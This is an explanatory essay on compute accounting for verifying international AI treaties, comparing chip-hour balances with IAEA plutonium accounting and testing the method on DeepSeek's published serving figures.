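# Checking a country's reported AI use against the chips it has installed

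## What the check compares, and the sum behind it

Compute accounting is a proposed method for checking whether a country is secretly training large AI models. Inspectors add up the computing work the country has reported, estimate how much work its AI chips could have done in the same period, and compare the two figures. A large difference means the chips could have done work the country did not report. Nuclear inspectors already do similar accounting for plutonium and uranium.

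An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. The simplest version of the check starts from the number of tokens AI services handle, which companies already count for billing. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about a word or part of one. A state's declared traffic is the tokens, users and models it reports for a period, and its installed capacity is the work its chips could have done in that period.

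*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, defines compute accounting and sets out three ways of doing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes much the same sum. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that five include some reporting of how chips are used and three include re-running declared work.

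### Why ban training and leave inference alone

Training a model means passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or write code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) but let people keep using the AI they already have. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

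In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft treaty, would permit inference on existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He worries about their successors, which would have to be trained. Training is also easier to police than inference. By his figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few GPUs in a single cluster can then run it. Once a dangerous model exists, a state can hardly prove that it has deleted every copy, so inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters for signs of its use. Stopping the training run avoids that monitoring. It also preserves the economic benefits of AI, which matters for whether any government would sign.

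The check is difficult because the permitted activity and the forbidden one run on the same machines. During training, a chip passes text forward through the model, much as it does in inference, then works backwards to find how each weight should change and updates the weights. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at training is usually good at inference, and vice versa.

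In current practice, training a model and running it can share a chip within a single project. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats running the text generator and the trainer on the same GPUs as the default for a single eight-GPU server. It recommends moving the generator's copy of the weights into ordinary memory during the training step. *DeltaServe* (2026) fine-tunes a model (gives it a short round of extra training) on GPUs that are serving users at the same time. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre therefore learns how much work was possible, but very little about what kind it was.

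### The terms in the sum

Input tokens are what the model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what it writes, including the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A chip can process thousands of input tokens in parallel, but it has to generate output one token at a time, with a fresh pass through the model for each, so it usually gets through far more input than output in an hour.

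If a thousand requests begin with the same long set of instructions, the operator can process that text once, store the intermediate results, and reuse them. Tokens handled this way are called cached input. They are included in the traffic figures like any other tokens, but they require almost no computation.

Batching means handling many users' requests together. The chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for every output token, which is slow, but a batch shares each fetch among many users. Bigger batches produce more tokens per chip but make each user wait longer, so an operator who promises quick replies runs smaller batches and gets fewer tokens from the same chips.

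Throughput is the number of tokens one chip delivers per hour for a given model and settings, though engineers usually quote it per second. Utilization is the chip's rate of useful arithmetic as a share of its peak rate. It differs from busy time, which is the share of time the chip is doing anything at all. A chip that spends most of each second waiting for its memory can be busy all day at a utilization of a few percent.

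A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, and the balance is then:

**Unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours × share available) − the sum, over all declared models, of (input tokens ÷ input throughput + output tokens ÷ output throughput)**

The first bracket is the installed capacity. The share available allows for chips that are broken, under maintenance or still in their crates. The second part converts each model's traffic into the chip time it should have needed. Inspectors also subtract any other work the state declares, such as a small training run that the agreement permits. Cached tokens have to be left out of the input figure or counted separately at a much higher throughput, because otherwise the sum would include chip time that was never used.

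### A toy fleet

Suppose a state has 100,000 working chips and the period is 30 days, or 720 hours, so the fleet had 72 million chip-hours. The state declares 180 trillion output tokens from one model and, for simplicity, no input. Inspectors believe that a chip running this model produces 1,000 tokens per second. That figure is invented but not unreasonable. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark of 668 tokens per second for a 13-billion-weight model on a single Nvidia A100, which was already an ageing chip.

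At 1,000 tokens per second, one chip produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so 180 trillion tokens need 50 million chip-hours. The declared traffic accounts for 50 million of the 72 million chip-hours and leaves 22 million unaccounted for.

Now suppose the inspectors had the throughput slightly wrong. The declared tokens and the number of chips stay exactly as they were.

| True throughput (tokens per second per chip) | Chip-hours the traffic really used | Chip-hours really free |
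|---|---|---|
| 800 | 62.5 million | 9.5 million |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 22 million |
| 1,200 | 41.7 million | 30.3 million |

If each chip actually produced 1,200 tokens per second, 20% more than the inspectors assumed, the state had 30.3 million free chip-hours, 8.3 million more than the inspectors calculated. If only 90% of the chips were available, capacity falls to 64.8 million chip-hours, and the gap at 1,000 tokens per second shrinks from 22 million to 14.8 million. If the state also served 360 trillion input tokens, at an assumed 10,000 per second, that would account for another 10 million chip-hours, or 5 million if half of those tokens came from the cache.

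The throughput error works in both directions, and the consequences differ. **Inspectors who assume too low a throughput miss hidden work. Inspectors who assume too high a throughput accuse an honest state.**

Suppose the same state declares 259.2 trillion output tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, that takes 72 million chip-hours, which is the whole fleet running all month. If 1,000 is the true rate but inspectors assume 1,200, they will count only 60 million chip-hours and ask the state to explain 12 million that it actually used for declared traffic. If the true rate is 1,200 but inspectors assume 1,000, they will find nothing unexplained, even though the state had 12 million chip-hours free, equal to the entire fleet running for five days.

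The hidden hours equal the hours that inspectors think the traffic explains, multiplied by (1 − assumed throughput ÷ true throughput). The error grows with traffic, so a state with a large, busy AI industry has more room to hide a training run than a state with a small one, even if inspectors know both states' throughput equally well. A balance near zero is not enough on its own to clear a state.

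Baker and colleagues would have inspectors estimate on the high side how much work a state's chips can do, so that the state cannot gain hidden capacity by running them better than the inspectors assumed. They accept that honest states might then fail to account for all their chips. Some would have good reasons, such as running a service that sacrifices throughput to reply faster. High estimates seem right for a first screening, because inspectors can discuss a false alarm with the state but cannot follow up on a run they missed. But if the estimates are so high that every state shows a large gap every month, inspectors can no longer learn anything from the gap.

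### Reading a gap

Even a correctly measured gap has several possible causes, and idleness is probably the most common. Traffic rises and falls through the day, and operators buy enough chips for the peak. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that clusters serving users have a lot of idle capacity off-peak for this reason. Their system, *Valve*, which the Chinese company Tencent built with Peking University, filled that capacity on 8,054 GPUs with inference jobs that nobody was waiting for. Average use of the cluster rose by 34.6%, which they equate to saving 2,170 GPUs.

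That result supports an honest state's claim that a large share of a normal fleet sits idle. It also weakens the state's case, because it shows that an operator can use the idle time, as *DeltaServe* does for training. It is less clear whether a large training run could rely on this spare capacity, since it would need many well-connected chips at the same time and spare capacity tends to be fragmented.

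The gap may also contain research experiments, permitted training below the treaty's limit, or work unrelated to AI, because data-centre GPUs also run other kinds of computation. Unexplained capacity is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it proves nothing by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to such ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific site or organisation, and could then insist on more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost.

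### Where the sum can go wrong

Three uncertainties decide how much a gap is worth: utilization, efficiency and honest reporting. Utilization and efficiency both act through throughput:

**Tokens per second = peak FLOP per second × utilization ÷ FLOP per token**

Utilization is the more variable of the two. Baker and colleagues put its range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well engineers have set it up. Their cost estimate assumes an Nvidia H100 chip that performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second and a model with 70 billion weights that needs two operations per weight for each token. At full utilization that chip would process about 14,000 tokens per second, compared with about 12,700 at 90% and about 140 at 1%. The toy fleet's 1,000 tokens per second corresponds to roughly 7% utilization. Knowing the workload and the chip would narrow the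 range a good deal for inspectors, but the 20% error in the toy example still looks modest.

Efficiency here means how little arithmetic a state's models and software need for each token. A model that uses all its weights for each token can need several times as much arithmetic as a model of the same size that uses only some of them, and an outsider may not know which kind a state is running. Declared training runs have a similar problem, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25.

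Better engineering knowledge does not solve the problem of dishonest reporting. A state that wants to hide training has an incentive to overstate its traffic. In the toy fleet, reporting 79 trillion invented output tokens on top of the real 180 trillion would hide the 22 million spare chip-hours.

Customers of AI companies already face a small version of this problem. They pay by the token, and *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that the bill may include hidden reasoning tokens, which creates a problem of trust. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a way to tie the metered count, including the effect of caching, to the computation the provider actually ran. Even honest operators may count differently, because there is no generally accepted standard for compute accounting, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has noted.

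The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic about verifying the physical side. It lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It adds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

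## How nuclear inspectors balance plutonium and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material into weapons. Its inspectors have compared stocks of plutonium and uranium with operators' books for about half a century. They have error estimates for each type of plant, and a few badly wrong balances have exposed the method's weak points. Compute accounting has no such record yet, so the nuclear record is the best available guide to how much a balance can detect.

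Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise its share. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant chops up the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb.

### The balance and its error

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) divides nuclear sites into material balance areas, each with its own books. At the end of each period, normally a year, the operator measures everything on hand and inspectors check the result. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is then:

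**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Receipts include anything that adds material to the area, such as plutonium produced in a reactor. Shipments include anything that removes it, such as measured waste. Suppose a plant opens the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. Its books show 70 kg. If the operator then measures 67 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

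In areas that hold only countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure points to an accounting mistake or something more serious, such as diversion. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never balance exactly, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. Even an honest plant can have a negative MUF, which is an apparent gain of plutonium.

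The IAEA publishes the error it expects when an operator closes a balance. It ranges from 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants to 1% for plutonium at reprocessing plants, and reaches 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. These are standard errors, which measure the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement alone produces. If the errors in the four terms are independent, they combine like this:

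**σMUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing)**

With a 1% error on each term, the plant in the example has a σMUF of about 5.6 kg. Its MUF of 3 kg is roughly half a standard error, so it gives inspectors no reason to suspect a theft, though it doesn't rule one out.

Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so they average out as the operator takes more measurements. A systematic error, such as the error from a scale that always reads 1% low, stays the same however often the operator uses the scale. Inspectors can estimate it by testing the instrument against a standard of known weight.

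### Setting the alarm

Inspectors start by assuming that nothing is missing. If so, MUF should scatter around zero with the standard error above, and they investigate when MUF is too large for that assumption to be believable. A lower threshold for investigating catches more real losses but also produces more false alarms. The IAEA describes thresholds of two or three standard errors, and generally keeps the chance of a false alarm small, for example 1%.

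The size of loss that inspectors can reliably detect is well above the threshold itself. Take a false-alarm rate of 5%. If nothing is missing, MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so inspectors set the alarm there. Now suppose someone removes exactly that amount. MUF will scatter around the alarm level and cross it only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

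**Smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × σMUF**

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the multiplier rises to about 3.97.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but critics still consider them too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists plutonium bombs that would need far less than 8 kg.

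Detection also has to come early enough for other governments to react. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would take one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months from spent fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the corresponding detection goals: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. An annual balance cannot meet the one-month goal by itself. Edwin Lyman, a critic of the system and a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that the IAEA can relax these goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

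### A plant too large for its own error

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Lyman revisits. Miller considered the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His result implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through it each year. At a 1% error, σMUF is about 75 kg, and 3.29 times that is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

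The annual balance is close to useless for detecting the removal of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. If someone removed 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if none had been removed.

The percentage error is respectable, and most industries would be happy with it. The trouble comes from multiplying it by so much plutonium. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, describe a much smaller plant at Karlsruhe in Germany that produced around 300 kg a year. Applying Miller's formula to both plants, and to shorter periods at the larger one, gives:

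| Balance | Plutonium processed | Standard error at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, one year | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Rokkasho, one year | 7,480 kg | 75 kg | 246 kg |
| Rokkasho, one month | 623 kg | 6.2 kg | 21 kg |
| Rokkasho, one week | 144 kg | 1.4 kg | 4.7 kg |

Miller found that weekly balances could reveal the sudden removal of 8 kg. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators would instead have to measure plutonium while it moves through the pipes and tanks, a method called near-real-time accountancy. The error in those measurements would add to the figures in the table.

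Someone could also steal a little every week. If the weekly errors are random, they partly cancel, and a year of weekly balances could reliably detect a total loss of about 34 kg. If the errors are systematic, they add up in full, and the detectable loss is again 246 kg. A real plant has both kinds of error, so its detectable loss is somewhere between the two.

Miller thought plutonium accounting could improve if operators reduced measurement errors, balanced their material in near real time and got better at measuring plutonium in waste. Lyman found little progress by 2005. New detectors had improved waste measurement, but they worked best on pure, well-understood material. The IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing was still 1% in 2001 and in the 2022 glossary.

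Earlier, the IAEA had in effect acknowledged the problem by using a relaxed goal based on what measurements could realistically detect, but it had dropped that goal by 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, though Lyman suspects it also hid an embarrassing number.

Ehinger and Johnson are more hopeful about Rokkasho. They expect success there after three decades in which inspectors learned to get involved while a plant is being designed, take more of their own measurements and automate data collection. A few years earlier, Lyman had pointed out that he had seen no report claiming the plant could meet the detection goals. The two positions are compatible because Miller's estimated limit applies only to the annual balance, while the safeguards at Rokkasho also include a good deal of monitoring that does not depend on that balance. Miller's arithmetic seems sound, and better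 instruments have not removed the problem of scale.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes, and a leak nobody noticed

At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, workers made plutonium into reactor fuel inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, the operator noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment. The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States built a detector to measure the plutonium in place. Lyman puts the detector's overall error at about 15%.

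By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the glove boxes, the detector's 15% error would be about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, so the detector could not rule out a diversion. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes, remove the plutonium and analyse it chemically. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the dispute public.

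Japanese officials then confirmed that the material had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. The operator shut the plant, recovered the plutonium and replaced the equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the discrepancy became public, the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

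Nobody showed that any plutonium had left Tokai. The Japanese critic Dr Takagi thought a diversion unlikely, but he told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*) that other countries could suspect one if inspectors failed to find the material. Even an honest state therefore has reason to want a precise balance.

The THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, had a real loss from its process when a pipe began leaking inside the plant, at the point where it fed one of the two tanks in which staff measured incoming plutonium. By the time the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), told the public in May 2005, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped over about nine months. Lyman, writing that autumn, put the contents at 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. That much plutonium is almost 24 significant quantities.

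Accountants raised the alarm in March 2005, when they noticed an abnormal gap between the plutonium that reactor operators had reportedly shipped and the plutonium THORP had measured on arrival. A month later, staff confirmed that the missing material had leaked. Several safety instruments that should have revealed the leak were faulty.

The accounts revealed the loss about eight months after it started, while the goal for separated plutonium is to detect a loss within one month. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. But BNFL's own review of the leak described the accounting system as a tool for overall balances that could not follow material in real time, and recommended adding a system to track material promptly. Lyman also found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who had access to plant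 data, noticed the leak before the operator did.

### What seals, cameras and visits add

Safeguards agreements make accounting the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as complements. A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container since they last measured its contents, so they do not have to measure everything again. When a reactor runs for more than a year without refuelling, they can rely on the seal on its core and examine the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Cameras can show whether anyone moved material between visits.

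These measures make up for a weakness of the balance. At a large plant, a thief can take an amount that is small compared with σMUF without falsifying the records, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. But the thief still has to get the plutonium out of the building, and a camera at the exit is no less sensitive when the plant's annual throughput is larger.

A state can also keep MUF near zero by falsifying its books. It might remove plutonium from a container and continue to report the full amount. The sum will balance perfectly, and inspectors can only discover the theft by measuring the container. They therefore measure a random sample and compare the results with the operator's figures. To decide how many containers to check, they use:

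**Sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

Here N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number a thief would need to empty to get one significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would need to empty four. Inspectors need to check 438 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four. The formula assumes they will recognise an empty container when they measure it.

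A state could also record fictitious losses as waste, which lowers MUF to a plausible value if nobody checks the waste. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" and looks for unusual trends in them.

If inspectors announce their visit, a state could borrow plutonium from one plant to cover a shortage at another. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both plants at about the same time. At fuel fabrication plants, they arrive at random on short notice, and operators send them operating data in near real time, so a state has little chance to rearrange its stock beforehand.

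Monitoring was intensive even at the Karlsruhe plant, which operated at a modest scale. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. They copied readings from paper charts that recorded activity in 25 tanks, and several times used the readings to settle discrepancies or confirm what the operator had told them. The charts belonged to the operator, but to fake them, it would have had to alter many separate recordings so that they still agreed.

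These safeguards work best when the host country cooperates. Lyman cites members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards, who considered full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. He concludes that even a sophisticated system will probably fail with a hostile state, which is the case that matters most. An AI agreement between rivals would start closer to that case than Rokkasho did.

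### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium that a plant has not used is still there at the end of the year, so inspectors can measure it as closing stock. An unused chip-hour is lost once the hour passes. The computing balance therefore has no closing stock, and idle time ends up in the gap between installed capacity and reported use, together with any hidden training. An honest state's plutonium balance should show no material unaccounted for (MUF) apart from measurement error, but its unexplained computing capacity could be a third of its fleet, and inspectors would not know in advance what figure to expect.

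This undermines the statistical test as well as the balance. A threshold of two or three standard errors is measured from an expected value, which for plutonium is zero. For chips, inspectors would first have to estimate how much idleness is normal, and a state would have an incentive to argue for a high estimate.

Inspectors also cannot measure past chip use again. They resolved the Tokai dispute by having the glove boxes opened, years after the powder had settled there. But if they doubt a state's computing figures for March, they cannot go back in June and recount the chip-hours. They depend on records made at the time, so trustworthy monitoring during the period matters more for chips than for plutonium. The Karlsruhe charts are a closer model for such monitoring than the annual stocktaking.

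The amount of plutonium entering a plant is also uncertain. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that since 1977 it had measured 206 kg less plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant than reactor operators had estimated they were sending. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know those figures so precisely. A chip fleet has a firmer upper limit, since 100,000 chips cannot supply more than 2.4 million chip-hours a day.

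Inspectors can also treat the chips as items, the category where MUF should be zero. A large training run needs many chips at once, so under the sampling formula a small sample is enough to detect chips diverted for one. If a state declares 100,000 chips in a data centre but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 47 randomly chosen positions have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

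That count confirms how much work the declared chips could do, but not what they did. It also misses chips at sites the state never declared, just as a plutonium balance misses a secret reprocessing plant. If a state does not intend to use some of its capacity, inspectors could switch off and seal those racks of chips to verify that they stay idle, but the state would then be unable to use them at peak hours.

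Computing accounts are weakest where they convert declared work into chip-hours. A kilogram of plutonium is the same amount in every plant, and laboratories can calibrate their instruments against certified reference samples. The chip time needed per token, however, varies with the model, the chip and the settings.

In the toy fleet from the previous section, declared traffic accounted for 50 million of 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors could estimate throughput with a standard error of 1%, as for plutonium, the standard error would be 0.5 million chip-hours, and they could reliably detect about 1.6 million chip-hours of hidden work. With a 20% error, the standard error would be 10 million and the detectable amount would rise to 33 million, almost half the fleet's total. Both estimates also require inspectors to know how much of the fleet was honestly idle. How serious the margin is depends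 on how much computing a violation needs, the equivalent of the 8 kg for plutonium.

The throughput error is also likely to be systematic. If inspectors underestimate a model's speed by 20% in January, they will probably do so in every monthly balance that year. Inspectors could come closest to a reference weight by running the declared model on the state's own chips and timing it. But the result holds only for the settings and requests used in that test, and the operator can change both the next day.

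## DeepSeek's published day of traffic, with tokens and chips on both sides

AI companies sometimes announce how many tokens they handle or how many chips they have, but almost never both for the same service over the same hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published both on 1 March 2025, in an overview on GitHub of the system that served its V3 and R1 models. R1 is a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers.

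Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a repost of the overview by a company that rents out GPUs, gives these figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time:

| Item | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion cached |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Nodes serving users, average | 226.75 |
| Nodes serving users, peak | 278 |
| Input speed per node | 73,700 tokens per second, cached tokens included |
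| Output speed per node | 14,800 tokens per second |

A node here is a server with eight H800 chips, so the average fleet was 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

### A balance that closes to within one chip

DeepSeek read input on one group of nodes and wrote output on another, so an inspector can work out the two needs separately and add them. A day has 86,400 seconds:

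**Input nodes = 608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400) ≈ 95.5**

**Output nodes = 168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400) ≈ 131.4**

Together they come to 226.9 nodes, compared with the 226.75 DeepSeek reported. The difference is less than one chip, or about 0.05% of the fleet. The IAEA expects a standard error 20 times that size when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium.

Independent measurements would hardly agree so well, and these are probably not independent. DeepSeek calls the two speeds averages, and DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), the company's list of its published software, labels them production data. An average speed is the number of tokens divided by the node time spent on them. If DeepSeek calculated its speeds that way, dividing the tokens by the speed only returns the number of nodes it started with. Leaving out the seconds:

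**Nodes = tokens ÷ speed = tokens ÷ (tokens ÷ nodes) = nodes**

This is an inference, since DeepSeek did not publish the calculation, but the size of the difference supports it. DeepSeek rounded both speeds to the nearest hundred, which could shift the total by half a node in either direction, and the actual difference is much smaller than that.

DeepSeek's token and chip figures would still agree if the company had lied about what its chips were doing. If 25 of the 131 output nodes had spent the day on secret training while listed as serving users, the other 106 would have had to write the 168 billion tokens at about 18,300 per second each, slightly below the speed DeepSeek reached in its own tests. Dividing the tokens by all 131 nodes would still have given the published 14,800 per second per node. There is no sign that DeepSeek did this, but it could not be detected from the published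 figures.

The cost and revenue figures in the overview are no better as a check, because they are calculated from the chip and token counts. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported a daily cost of $87,072, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That is 43,536 chip-hours, or exactly 1,814 chips for 24 hours. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of $562,027 is likewise the token count multiplied by R1's prices. Real payments would be better evidence, because customers and banks keep their own records. But DeepSeek's app and website were free, V3 cost less than R1, and night-time users got a discount, so an inspector could not calculate the token count from receipts.

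### Borrowing a speed

For a real test, an inspector needs a speed that does not come from the traffic figures. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), published two months later, is one possible source. It describes how the team behind SGLang, a free program for running language models, tried to match DeepSeek's system on 12 rented nodes. It also compares the results with DeepSeek's profile, a set of speeds that DeepSeek measured under test conditions and published separately.

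The table below applies three sets of test speeds to DeepSeek's day of traffic. It excludes cached input because the tests did not use any, leaving 266 billion input tokens.

| Source of the speeds | Input tokens per second per node | Output tokens per second per node | Nodes the traffic needed | Nodes unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own profile | 62,713 | 18,598 | 154 | 73 |
| LMSYS, 2,000-token inputs | 52,300 | 22,300 | 146 | 81 |
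| LMSYS, 4,000-token inputs | 50,302 | 17,373 | 173 | 54 |

The calculation that matched the fleet to within one chip now leaves between 24% and 36% of the chips unexplained. Most or all of that gap could be innocent. LMSYS tested input and output separately and assumed that neither slowed the other. In live service, traffic arrives unevenly and some nodes wait for work. LMSYS notes that DeepSeek's profile shows roughly twice the input speed of its live service. An inspector would have to decide how much of that difference is normal when serving real users, and only DeepSeek has the data to answer that.

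The 4,000-token row is probably the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek's model had an average of 4,989 tokens of earlier text in memory for each token it wrote. But this row also depends most on DeepSeek. SGLang could not yet fully run a feature that lets the model predict more than one token at a time, so LMSYS simulated it and slowed part of the calculation to match DeepSeek's profile. All the LMSYS tests also used software libraries that DeepSeek wrote, so their speeds are not necessarily independent of DeepSeek.

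Before those optimisations, the same nodes produced output 5.2 times more slowly. At that speed, DeepSeek's output alone would have needed about 454 nodes, twice the fleet. An inspector who had timed the model with ordinary software would have concluded that DeepSeek had invented much of its traffic. Promising users quick replies also lowers each chip's total output. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a benchmark page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 74.2 tokens per second per chip when every user receives 50 tokens per second, against a peak of 1,376 across the settings tested.

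### What the unexplained chips could train

V3's training is an example of what such a gap could mean. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the final training run took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Training it to handle longer inputs took 119,000, and the final adjustments to its behaviour took 5,000.

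The average serving fleet of 1,814 chips could supply that total in 64 days if it did nothing else. The 54 to 81 unexplained nodes would need six to nine months, assuming they trained as efficiently as the larger cluster.

At the reported rate, serving took about 1.3 million chip-hours over 30 days. Under the nuclear formula, if that figure had a 1% standard error, inspectors could reliably detect as few as about 43,000 hidden chip-hours a month. A state that stayed just below this level would need more than five years to repeat V3's training. With a 20% error, the threshold rises to about 860,000 chip-hours a month, and the state would need little more than three months. Both cases assume that the error is systematic.

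DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research and the trial runs in which its engineers tested designs and data, so the whole project needed more computing than the final run. The report does not give the additional amount. A state training in secret would also have to hide its trial runs or pass them off as permitted research.

### Chips that change jobs at night

Because DeepSeek's users were mostly awake at the same time, the company used all its nodes for serving during the busy daytime hours and moved some to research and training at night. Over the 24 hours, the number of nodes used for serving averaged 51.25 below the peak of 278. If all 278 nodes were available all day, about 9,840 chip-hours went to something other than serving.

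The chips freed at night could have supplied the 5,000 chip-hours for V3's final adjustments in about half a day and the 119,000 for training it on longer inputs in 12 days. Repeating the whole run would have taken more than nine months. Short rounds of extra training on an existing model are therefore much easier to fit into the nights than training a new one. A large run would also have to save its progress and stop every morning, then restart in the evening.

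DeepSeek's average of 226.75 nodes includes only those it counted as serving, so if a node moved to training at midnight, the balance left out its training hours. The capacity side of a treaty balance would have to include every chip the operator has, whatever it is used for.

Even then, a monthly total would hide the daily pattern of use. If inspectors knew the true speeds and counted all 278 nodes for 30 days, they would find about 295,000 unexplained chip-hours, 18% of capacity. That total could result from a few chips in every rack sitting idle around the clock, or from the operator running all 278 nodes for 16 hours a day and moving 154 of them, more than 1,200 chips, to training for the other eight. Only the second case gives the operator enough chips at the same time for a large training run.

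Hourly reports of tokens and serving nodes would separate the two and help inspectors estimate how fast a node can run. The nodes are presumably close to full in the busiest hour, so the tokens each node delivers in that hour are a minimum for what it can do. If an output node writes 18,000 tokens per second at 3 p.m. and 9,000 at 4 a.m., about half its capacity was free at 4 a.m., and inspectors can work this out without an outside benchmark. Differences in the requests people make at night would make the comparison somewhat less accurate.

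A hidden job that ran at the same rate day and night would escape this test, because it would also lower output in the busiest hour. Hourly reporting therefore works best against an operator who uses spare capacity only when it is available. To catch one who sets chips aside permanently, inspectors would still need an independent figure for chip speed. DeepSeek charted its serving nodes but gave token totals only for the full day.

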